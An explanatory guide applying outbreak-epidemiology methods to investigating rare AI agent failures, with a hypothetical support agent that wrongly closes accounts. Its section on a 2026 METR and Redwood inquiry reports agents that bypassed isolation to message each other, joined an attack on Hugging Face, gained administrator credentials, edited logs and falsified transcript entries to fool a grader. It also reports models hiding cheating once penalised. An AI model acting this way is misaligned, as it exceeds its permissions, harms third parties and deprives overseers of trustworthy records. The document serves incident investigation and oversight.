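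The last element is the chain of custody, a continuous record of who has handled the evidence. For an AI failure, a shared document with one line per action may be enough. Each line gives the time, the person or program, the item, what they did to it and why. One entry in the support case might record that at 10:42 an engineer exported a customer's memory notes through a read-only account. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the parts of an agent system may run on machines whose clocks show different times, so the log should note any difference.

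The custody log should cover what people did before they realised they were investigating. If nobody records the support engineer's first reruns, those test sessions will look like sessions with real customers who asked for a delay and got one. They would be counted in the denominator as successes, and one might be used as a comparison run.

An AI tool that analyzes the evidence should also have a read-only copy and no way to send data out. A transcript may contain hidden instructions that misled the first agent, and these could mislead an analysis agent too. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that such agents could be made to disclose information or insert it into a report.

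### How an investigation spoils its own evidence

Continuing the failed session is the easiest way to spoil the evidence. Every new message adds to the context, and the harness may shorten or drop older material to make room. With the idle bug in Claude Code, for example, if an investigator had returned from a long lunch and typed a question into the failed session, the harness would have deleted most of the model's earlier reasoning before the model answered.

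People usually ask the model "Why did you do that?", as they would ask an employee. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation isn't guaranteed to match what caused the earlier choice. If the support agent replies that the customer seemed to want to leave, that may be the real cause, or only a plausible explanation for a transcript that ends in a closed account. The wording of the question also matters. "Why did you close the account by mistake?" implies that there was a mistake, so the model will probably explain one.

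Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, though still imperfect. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a task before they did it, so such text is a useful lead. The same study found that penalising models for these thoughts can teach them to hide the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues also cite work from 2023 in which the written reasoning did not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

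More recent evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers an incident at OpenAI. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After a technical reset, one agent saw messages it had written and, according to its reasoning, did not remember sending them. If an investigator had asked that agent about the messages, it might well have denied writing them. METR also used a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to summarise what other agents had done, and found that it often adopted their point of view uncritically. In one case, its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A second analysis agent reviewed the case for METR and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the action. These explanations of other agents' conduct are only indirect evidence about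 self-explanation, but they suggest that a model's account of a transcript will tend to be too kind to the agent in it.

An investigator who still wants to ask the agent why it failed should do so in a copy of the saved session and treat the answer as a hypothesis. If the answer cites an ambiguous note in memory as the cause, the investigator can check whether the note was in the context and, later, test what happens without it.

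If the agent has memory, the damage can spread to other sessions. When an engineer tells the live agent that it was wrong to close the account, the agent may save a rule against closing accounts. That rule may protect the next customer, but anyone who later tries to reproduce the failure will be testing an agent that already has a rule against it. If the company needs such a rule at once, it should copy the memory before adding the rule and record when the rule took effect.

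Publication can spoil evidence more slowly. Vendors train models on text from the web, so if a company posts a full transcript, later models may learn from it. A future model might then avoid the mistake in the published scenario but still make it elsewhere, or it might imitate the bad example. The effect of a single transcript is hard to estimate. In a related case from the METR inquiry, many of the agents had drawn on a published paper about their test and wrongly concluded from it that a grader would check how they had reached their answers. Much of their later behaviour followed from that belief. A company can reduce the risk by publishing a summary first and keeping some cases private for later tests.

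### The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI

The incident took place in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The case is an unusually well-documented example of investigators being unable to take agents' records at face value, although the failure was hardly rare, given how many agents took part.

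By the second visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much of the record these covered, METR drew 100 random messages from a copy of the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of them to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. After a larger check, it estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

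For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple keyword search to collect every transcript that mentioned the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. When METR repeated its test with another 100 messages, it found the exact action behind 93 and the probable source of six more. It concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one miss in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%, so the sample only just supports "well over." The transcripts capture only a bit over 90% of the activity, because resets erased parts of some and others stopped early.

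Any company with two independent records can do the same check. The support company could pick 100 closures from its accounts database and see whether each has a matching trace. If ten don't, the set of traces is incomplete, and the investigators should find out what is missing before they calculate any rates.

Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts in six days, as many ran to millions of tokens. METR had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search all of them for twelve kinds of behaviour. The researchers then read passages the agents picked out, along with some random ones. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit, provided free by OpenAI. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR admits that it had to rely substantially on the agents. They made mistakes that took a while to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early figure. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one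 of the two models under investigation, and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries, in which the log differed from what the agent had done or received. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed several cases. The agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool an automated grader and were not thinking about human investigators. All the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious experiments. METR can't rule out falsifications good enough to leave no trace, but argues that if agents had managed any, it would probably also have found some half-successful attempts. That argument seems reasonable, though it depends on the same imperfect search.

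METR learned of the falsified entries only on its third visit, after it had submitted two versions of its report. An earlier search for deception had missed them. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, the report's readers would have had no reason to doubt the record of the agents' actions.

The inquiry also shows the value of keeping logs where agents can't reach them. Many agents edited or deleted logs within their own environment, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a separate route, so these edits did not affect what METR read. The message board was less secure. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the period under study, and by 19 July agents had enough control of the system behind it that they could have altered it. METR thinks it unlikely that they made important changes, but cannot rule it out. A copy from 13 July would have left less time for tampering but would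 not have ruled it out, because agents had already obtained administrator credentials for that system by then.

The timing of events was also uncertain because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. METR estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent had seen the real time. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test over-represented stretches with many known times, so the errors elsewhere are probably larger. An investigator could trust the broad sequence of events, but not a claim that one agent acted just before another where known times were sparse.

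Other gaps came from the terms of access. After the incident, OpenAI took the sensible precaution of deactivating and encrypting the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR could not resample any of that model's decisions. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase the rest, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that, apart from redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

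METR caused some of the gaps itself. Its list of early searches ends with "some other sweeps we no longer recall". The researchers were also unsure whether two parts of a quoted message belonged together, and they no longer had the data to check. This is understandable given how little time they had, but a custody log covering the analysis as well as the evidence would have helped.

### METR's call for independent investigations

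METR had described a more ambitious kind of inquiry in late July, just before it went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly acts against its users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at several companies in a May 2026 report.

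The researchers would need to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough inquiry, the developer could remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changed. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

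At OpenAI, METR got the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but it did not get the main model or the training data. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The inquiry was therefore much closer to the narrow version, and METR can draw many conclusions about what the agents did but few about why the model was inclined to do it.

The main argument for having outsiders investigate is that a developer has little incentive to publish embarrassing findings about its own product, as Ezell and colleagues point out. However, outsiders see only what the developer gives them. The 285 transcripts, for example, were selected reasonably but still left out most of the activity. An independent team therefore needs a way to check whether its material is complete, such as a second record from which it can draw its own sample. An ordinary customer of a model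 vendor has no such access and can do little more than ask the vendor to preserve its records.

### The EU rule on altering a system

In the European Union, altering a system too soon may also break the law. The European Commission's current text of the AI Act's *Article 73* requires a provider to investigate a serious incident without delay after reporting it. Under paragraph 6, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. This gives the authorities a chance to respond, or at least to know that the system they will examine is no longer the original one.

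The rule binds only providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. It covers only high-risk systems and serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. It applies to investigations, and the same paragraph also requires corrective action. It gives no guidance on emergency fixes that happen to destroy evidence. It also might not stop a model vendor from making a routine update that removes the version that failed.

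Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to its page on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The amendments of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices. Because Article 73 covers only providers of high-risk systems, it's doubtful that it has much practical effect before December 2027. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published the final version when the Forum wrote its overview in the summer of 2026.

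Under the amendments, reports about a system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model usually go to the EU's AI Office instead of the national authority. Paragraph 6 also applies in those cases, according to the amending text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the company is still restricted from altering the system.

A company that the law doesn't cover could still adopt the principle. Anyone planning to change the support agent's prompt, memory or model would first tell whoever is responsible for the investigation, who would confirm that a copy exists.

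### Full logs and privacy

Complete logs kept for a long time help investigators of rare failures, because the first few cases may look like isolated complaints, and months can pass before anyone connects them. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but that an attacker who plants false memories gradually might go unnoticed for longer. The Act also doesn't explicitly require logs to cover tool calls, memory writes or delegation. The amendments postponed these logging duties, so for now most companies can choose how long to keep logs.

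There are also strong reasons not to keep every session. A customer who asks for more time to pay may mention an illness, a divorce or a lost job. If the company keeps every session for a year, one leak could expose all of it. European data protection law requires companies to collect and keep no more personal data than they need, and the possibility of a rare failure is a rather weak justification for keeping everything. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately cause an incident in the hope that the report will reveal a company's secrets.

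Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements under which the vendor stored no data by default. After a failure, the vendor may then have no record of it, and the investigation will depend on the customer's own logs. A business with such an agreement should decide beforehand what it will record itself.

For everyone else, Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They would allow a longer initial period for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or using customers' accounts. The support agent would qualify because it can close accounts. This seems a better compromise than one period for all systems, but it depends on somebody noticing the failure before the default period ends.

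Once an investigation has begun, the company could keep full traces of only the 40 cases and 400 ordinary sessions for comparison, about 0.2% of the 200,000 sessions. For the rest, it could keep just the time, software versions, tools used and outcome, which would still give it a denominator for calculating failure rates. But it should not delete the other traces until the line list of cases is reasonably settled, because investigators will want to search them if they widen their definition of a case.

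Redaction also has to wait, or at least be done on a copy. If a privacy filter replaces a customer's name and illness with placeholders, the text is no longer what the model received, and the model may respond to it differently. The company can encrypt the original, limit access to two or three named people, and give everyone else the redacted version. The custody log should show who opened the original each time and why.

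The company can limit what it publishes even further. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company logs from the part it discloses, and suggest that public reports use fixed categories instead of free text. An unusual combination of categories may still identify the company or person concerned. Broader categories protect people better but make it harder for another company to recognise that it has the same problem.

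## Defining a case and listing the cases

Once the traces are safe, investigators have to decide which ones count as cases. The support company has complaints about closed accounts, wrong due dates and rude answers, and two employees who sort them by intuition will reach different totals. Epidemiologists solve the same problem with patients by using a case definition, a written set of criteria that everyone on the team applies in the same way.

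### The parts of a case definition

An epidemiologist's case definition states what happened, to whom, where and when. The "what" has to be specific enough that two people would judge it the same way. CDC's *Toxicological Outbreak Investigation*, a training course, makes "vomiting or diarrhea" more precise by specifying three or more loose stools within 24 hours. The limits on person, place and time exclude unrelated illness. In an example from CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions*, a case is a student at a certain high school whose fever and cough began between 4 and 24 January 2023. A student whose cough starts in March isn't a case under this definition, though they may be just as ill.

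Investigators are often unsure about individual patients, so they sort cases into grades. A confirmed case usually has a positive laboratory test. A probable case has the typical symptoms without the test, and a suspected (or "possible") case has fewer of the symptoms. CDC notes that a patient may never move out of the lower grades because the test was expensive or the doctor thought it unnecessary.

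Most outbreak investigations start with a loose case definition, because the team may get only one chance to collect information from a hospital or household. Investigators tighten it before testing a hypothesis, because counting people who never had the illness as cases would make the comparison less accurate. When an illness is new and poorly understood, it can make sense to start with a narrow definition. The first definitions of AIDS and SARS were fairly specific, and investigators could broaden them once laboratory tests existed.

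A new case definition can change which cases are on the list even if the total stays the same. In 1989, officials investigating a new syndrome of severe muscle pain first required a count of at least 2,000 eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, per cubic millimetre of blood. They later lowered the threshold to 1,000 but also required muscle pain bad enough to disrupt daily life. A CDC exercise lists seven patients from that period, and four meet each definition. However, one patient with a count of 2,064 and milder pain meets only the old one, and another with a count of 1,670 and severe pain meets only the new one. AI investigators should therefore number each version of their definition and regrade every case when it changes.

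### Why the suspected cause stays out

According to CDC, a common mistake is putting the suspected cause into the case definition. In its example, investigators of an illness at a workplace suspect the west wing is the source. If they define a case as illness among people who worked in the west wing, every case will come from there, and they can't tell whether those people had a higher risk than other workers.

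In the support example, an investigator might suspect the notes that the agent saves about customers who are "thinking of leaving". Suppose the investigator defines a case as a wrongful closure in a session with such a note. Every case will then include a note, even if the notes have nothing to do with the failure. The list will omit customers who lost their accounts without a note, along with any clues in their sessions. Worse, the company could delete all the notes, see the number of cases fall to zero, and believe it had fixed the problem even if wrongful closures continued.

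A team can make the same mistake in its search. If it looks for cases only in sessions with a saved note, it will end up with the same useless list, however well it wrote the definition. Limiting cases by place can also cause the problem. In the toxicology course, one stricter definition for a group of sick schoolchildren requires that the child was in the school lunchroom, which is acceptable if nobody suspects the lunch. Model version raises the same difficulty for AI systems, because people naturally use it to say where a failure happened, and it is also one of the first things they blame.

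### A definition for the support agent

| Question | In an AI investigation | In the support case |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Observed behaviour that a reader can check in the trace | The agent issued a command to close an account although the customer had asked only for more time to pay |
| Where? | The product, and the model version if nobody suspects it | The live support agent, in any version |
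| When? | The period in which the run took place | Sessions from 1 to 14 June |
| Who? | The user group | Customers with an open account, excluding staff test sessions |

The behaviour needs the most care to define. It should be described by what the trace contains, such as a command to close the account. "The agent misunderstood the customer" is unsuitable because it is a theory about the model, and two readers are much more likely to disagree about it.

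A case is suspected when a complaint, an employee or an automated detector points to such a closure and nobody has checked it. It becomes probable if the accounts database shows that the agent's login closed the account during the session, and the customer reports having asked only for more time, but the trace is missing or incomplete. To confirm a case, an investigator needs the full trace, which must show the request for more time, no request to close the account, and the agent's command to close it. A second record, such as the accounts database, must contain a matching entry, because traces can be wrong, as METR found at OpenAI.

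The definition counts attempts to close an account, whether or not they succeeded. The company is supposed to require human approval for closures as soon as the first complaint looks credible. If the definition covered only completed closures, the count would drop to zero that day, even though the agent might still be trying to close accounts as often as before.

### Harm, near misses and the word "incident"

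*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident, which differ on whether harm must have occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts an alleged "harm or near harm". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU AI Act, in its definition of a serious incident, count only events that lead to harm. AIAAIC, another public repository, includes potential harm, but only if the event becomes public. California's law on frontier AI mostly requires actual harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

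A blocked closure would count as an incident under only some of these definitions. Investigators should still list it, because the attempt is evidence about the agent whatever the approver did afterwards. The company can apply a regulator's definition later to decide which cases it has to report, but it can't recover near misses it never recorded.

Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The support company might reasonably file one report about 40 closures, but its investigation needs 40 separate cases, because a single entry for "account closures in June" would hide the differences between them. The company also has to choose what to count. If the agent tried to close one customer's account in two sessions, that makes two cases and one affected customer.

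### Finding the cases

The cases that first raise concern are often, in CDC's words, "only a small and unrepresentative fraction" of the total. To find more in a disease outbreak, investigators write to clinics, telephone hospitals and ask patients whether they know anyone else who is ill. An AI investigator can look for more cases mainly through complaints, log searches and automated classifiers.

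Complaints come from people who noticed the failure, knew whom to tell and thought it worth the effort. A customer who was already considering leaving may never mention a closed account. Some complaints also never reach the complaints system, so asking the staff who reopen accounts whether they have seen the problem may uncover more cases. Even so, people report failures that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

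A log search takes the least work when the failure leaves a definite mark in the logs. The company can list every session in which the agent issued the command to close an account. The list will mix wrongful closures with ones the customers wanted, and it will miss any case where the agent got the same result another way, such as by setting the account's status to "inactive". The company can check the accounts database for those missed cases.

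What the customer asked for still has to be read, and for 200,000 sessions that takes an automated classifier, usually a language model instructed to flag sessions that fit the definition. These classifiers can fail without anyone noticing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines the built-in judge of an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects.

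The judge had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but it could score a conversation only on intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of the 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart, it filed 113 under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check didn't use any of these scores, because the developers had set it to fail only when the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The conversations came from a test program, and the count of 23 defects relies on one analyst's reading, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. The wiring fault doesn't depend on either, since the researchers could see it in the code. A company can guard against such a fault by adding some confirmed cases to the classifier's queue and checking that each one produces a flag.

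Human readers also miss defects. When two people independently read 80 of the conversations, they agreed on 72, but one found 15 defects and the other nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect. That is a good reason to have two people read each doubtful session.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the support company has 40 real cases in 200,000 sessions, and its classifier catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.3% of the other sessions. It will catch 38 real cases and wrongly flag about 600 other sessions, so only about 6% of the flagged sessions will be real cases.

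The cause is the low base rate, the small share of sessions that contain the failure. Ordinary sessions outnumber cases by 4,999 to one, so even if the classifier catches nearly every case, a tiny error rate on ordinary sessions produces more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one ordinary session in 5,000.

Six hundred false alarms are manageable, since one person spending three minutes on each flag could read them all in about four working days. Skipping the reading and treating every flag as a case would be a mistake, because most of the "cases" would be ordinary sessions. Comparing them with other ordinary sessions could easily hide a real difference.

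Combining the methods reduces the number of false alarms. If the agent closed 3,000 accounts in the two weeks, the company could run the classifier on those sessions alone. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it would wrongly flag about nine. The rate would probably be higher, since closures that customers wanted are the sessions most like cases, but even at 5% there would be only about 150 false alarms.

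The two cases that the classifier missed are harder to find because they are among 199,362 sessions without a flag. Someone who read 300 of those at random would have about a 0.3% chance of finding at least one. In this example, the company finds both because the customers complained. The company can also use complaints to check the classifier. If 15 of the 40 customers complained and the classifier had flagged 13 of those 15 cases, its catch rate would appear to be 87%, but with so few complaints, the true rate could still be 95%. The check also assumes that the classifier catches cases without a complaint as easily as cases with one, which may be untrue.

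### Estimating the rate from flags

It's tempting to skip the reading and correct the flagged rate with a formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard one, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

Here $p$ is the share of sessions the classifier flags, $s_e$ is the share of real cases it flags, and $s_p$ is the share of ordinary sessions it does not flag. With 638 flags, $s_e = 95\%$ and $s_p = 99.7\%$, the formula correctly gives 40 cases.

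But the answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the company put the rate at 0.28% when it was really 0.30%, the formula would give 82 cases from the same flags. If it put the rate at 0.32%, the formula would give about minus two. To measure the rate with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, the company would have to check about 75,000 ordinary sessions by hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, but for a failure this rare it is unstable even when the judge is good.

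Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't work when a detector flags nothing. It then returns zero or less, whatever the true rate, so a lack of flags can't show that failures are absent.

Having people read the flagged cases gives a better estimate because it removes the false alarms. Dividing the 38 confirmed cases by the catch rate of 0.95 gives 40. This estimate still depends on an accurate catch rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient set of examples may differ from those in the traffic being measured. In the support case, the convenient examples are the first few complaints, which are likely to be the most blatant closures, so testing a classifier on them may overstate its catch rate.

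### The line list

Investigators enter each case as a row in the line list. Here are six invented rows from the support case.

| Case | Grade | Session | Found | Version | Customer's request | Saved note in context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | 3 June, 10:12 | 10 June, complaint | 4.1 | "Two more weeks" | Yes | Closed |
| 2 | Confirmed | 4 June, 16:40 | 17 June, classifier | 4.1 | "Can I pay after payday?" | Yes | Closed |
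| 3 | Probable | 5 June, 09:05 | 12 June, complaint | 4.1 | More time, by the customer's account | Unknown | Closed |
| 4 | Confirmed | 8 June, 13:31 | 17 June, classifier | 4.2 | "Move it to July please" | No | Closed |
| 5 | Suspected | 9 June, 18:22 | 16 June, complaint | Unknown | Not yet checked | Unknown | Closed |
| 6 | Confirmed | 12 June, 11:47 | 12 June, approver | 4.2 | "I need an extension" | Yes | Blocked |

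The case number links the row to the saved trace and prevents anyone from entering the same session twice, once from a complaint and once from the classifier. The grade lets investigators drop the doubtful cases when they test an explanation.

The list has separate columns for when each failure happened and when it was found, because a failure may be found some time after it happens. CDC reproduces the line list for the 22 anthrax cases in the United States in 2001, when someone sent the bacteria through the mail. The first person diagnosed by laboratory test, on 4 October, was the eighth on the list to fall ill, so a chart of diagnosis dates would have put the start of the outbreak almost two weeks late. In the list of failures, the "found" column also records how each case was found, which will matter if the cluster turns out to be false.

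The customer's exact words let another reader check that the session meets the definition. A summary such as "payment query" would hide the one fact that makes the closure wrong. The version and the saved note are possible causes, so they belong in the list, where investigators can compare them across sessions, and not in the definition. Investigators should never change "unknown" to "no", because a missing trace doesn't show that there was no note. The last column separates near misses from closures and shows who needs an account reopened.

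Six rows are too few to support any conclusion about the note or the versions, but investigators can use them to decide where to look next. Case 4 had no saved note, so even if the note contributed to other closures, something else must account for this one.

### Clusters that are not real

A rise in cases can come from the way people detect them. Hospitals have documented many pseudo-outbreaks, which *Pseudo-squared* (Hasegawa, Sekar and colleagues, 2025) defines as increases in identified organisms without clinical evidence of infection.

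In 2023, a laboratory in Montréal grew tuberculosis bacteria from the lungs of a deceased organ donor. Surgeons had already transplanted the donor's lungs, heart and a kidney into three people, and doctors started treating all three for active tuberculosis. One doctor doubted the result because the donor had no risk factors. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis pseudo-outbreak due to laboratory cross-contamination* (Léveillé, Point and colleagues, 2024) reports that investigators looked for other positive samples the laboratory had handled at about the same time and identified four more patients.

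Their table of patients is in effect a line list, but besides symptoms it records the day each sample went through each stage of processing. Staff started the cultures for the donor and two other patients on the same day, and for a fourth patient one day earlier. Genetic sequencing found no difference between the bacteria from these four. Only the fourth patient had clear signs of tuberculosis, with a cavity in the lung, repeated positive tests and a history of living in or passing through a region where the disease is common. Contamination most likely spread through a vial of buffer solution that staff used for up to 14 samples at a time, sometimes over several days. The fifth patient did have tuberculosis, but a different strain. The transplant recipients stopped treatment after about three months.

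A faulty grader can contaminate results in much the same way. Suppose the support company saves money by giving its classifier 20 transcripts in one prompt. A blatant closure in one transcript might lead the model to flag others in the same prompt. The line list would show this pattern if it recorded which transcripts the model had graded together, and the company could check by regrading each transcript alone.

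A logging bug is harder to catch because the error is in the evidence. If the logging software attaches one customer's closure to another customer's session, every grader who reads that trace will see a wrongful closure. *Healthcare-Associated Invasive Mould Diseases*, a medical review, describes a similar problem. For ten months, a clinic collected skin samples using refillable saline bottles with mould growing in them, and 22 patients appeared to be infected. Retesting a contaminated sample gives another positive result, so the investigators had to examine the bottles and the patients' skin, which didn't fit the diagnosis. The support company would likewise have to look outside the trace, at the accounts database.

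A change to the detector can produce a sudden cluster of flags. If an update raises the classifier's false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, the number of flags rises from 638 to about 1,240 with no change in the agent. The company can check for this by running the old and new classifiers on the same saved week. Publicity has a similar effect on complaints. If one affected customer in ten complains before a newspaper story and four in ten complain after it, complaints will quadruple. Many of the new ones may concern old sessions, so the company should sort them by session date.

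In a Dutch hospital, a laboratory technician who carried MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, caused false cases by contaminating patients' samples over two and a half years. Houkes, Stohr and colleagues (2023), in *A pseudo-outbreak of MRSA due to laboratory contamination related to MRSA carriage*, judged contamination likely if the bacterium appeared in only one of a patient's samples. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a second sample is an independent record of the same session. Rerunning the agent is no substitute, because a rare failure seldom recurs, while a patient who carries MRSA will often test positive again.

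### Denominators and the AI epidemiology papers

The support agent's rate of 1 in 5,000 uses all 200,000 sessions as the denominator, but the case definition requires that the customer asked for more time to pay. If 10,000 sessions included such a request, the rate among them is 1 in 250, which is the relevant figure for a customer who is about to ask. The limits in the case definition also have to apply to the denominator, so staff test sessions have to be excluded from both the case count and the denominator.

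Several recent papers apply epidemiology to AI, mostly to this problem of turning counts into rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media reports. It compares the database with California's records from January 2019 to February 2025, since the state requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). When the researchers used each record to sort months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", the results agreed little more often than chance would predict.

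California also publishes the number of miles driven. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed almost flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. There is no equivalent measure of exposure for deepfakes, so the researchers, who analysed 296 incidents, estimated it from the number of users who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is a weak substitute because a bookmark doesn't show that anyone used the program, let alone to deceive someone. The researchers accept that their results describe patterns of reporting more than actual risk, and recommend that experts interpret them.

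Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, begin with something close to a case definition. Their "monitoring question" specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The exposure determines the denominator. In their main example, they estimate how many conversations about suicide or self-harm American users had with chatbots, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. From 2024 to 2025, the harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the total rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to a third.

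Those figures probably overstate the harm, because the researchers assumed that OpenAI's results for difficult test conversations apply to all conversations on the subject and to other companies' chatbots. The downward trend is more believable than the totals, but their own uncertainty model gives it a probability of only 59%. The paper also includes a count that mixes different kinds of report. An automated search of the AI Incident Database put the harm at two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, with almost all of the increase coming from two entries that each described many people or chatbots.

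Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes recording routine use instead of waiting for incidents. Whenever a professional consults an AI system, a second model would reduce the exchange to eight fields, including the task, the recommendation, how well it fits policy and evidence, and whether the professional overrode it. So far the only test has used 19 invented rheumatology patients. The scoring model was fairly consistent, giving the same policy score twice in 84% of cases and the same evidence score in 81%. Later studies will have to test whether the scores predict harm. Tempest-Walters also expects people to examine high-stakes cases more closely and so to find more faults in them. The support company would introduce the same bias if it read only the sessions of customers with large debts.

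"AI epidemiology" can also mean studying AI as an influence on people's health, alongside income or diet, as *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does.

These papers follow trends across thousands of exchanges or several years of news reports, and none traces an individual failure to its source. Mengesha and colleagues state that their method will not identify new mechanisms of harm. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish this kind of aggregate analysis from the causal analysis of single incidents, for which they cite the framework of Ezell and colleagues. The support company's problem falls between the two. The company has 40 similar failures, which are enough to compare with one another and with ordinary sessions, and few enough to read in full.

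## How many runs it takes to confirm or exclude a failure

The 40 cases on the support company's line list show that the agent tried to close accounts when customers had asked only for more time to pay. They don't show how likely it is to do so again in the same situation, which the company will need to know later to judge whether a repair has worked. A company with a single doubtful complaint first needs to find out whether its agent ever does this. In both cases, investigators have to run the model repeatedly, and the number of runs depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

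### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose each run fails with probability $p$ and no run affects another. One run succeeds with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all $n$ runs succeed is

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ runs}) = (1-p)^n$$

At the support agent's average failure rate of 1 in 5,000, twenty fresh runs have a 99.6% chance of producing no failures. In the example's sessions that include a request for more time, the rate is 1 in 250, and twenty runs still have a 92% chance of producing no failures.

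To find how many runs give a 95% chance of at least one failure, an investigator sets the formula equal to 5% and solves for $n$. The answer is close to $3/p$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 20 runs | Chance of no failure in 300 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 44% | Under 0.001% | 74 |
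| 1% | 82% | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 250 | 92% | 30% | 748 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 99.6% | 94% | About 15,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.998% | 99.97% | About 3 million |

A company can afford 15,000 runs of a short chat, but perhaps not of an agent that takes fifty steps per task. It would also learn fairly little about the failure rate from that many runs. It should expect about three failures, and if only one appeared, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 590,000 to 1 in 2,700. Somebody would also have to read about 45 false alarms, because the classifier wrongly flags 0.3% of runs.

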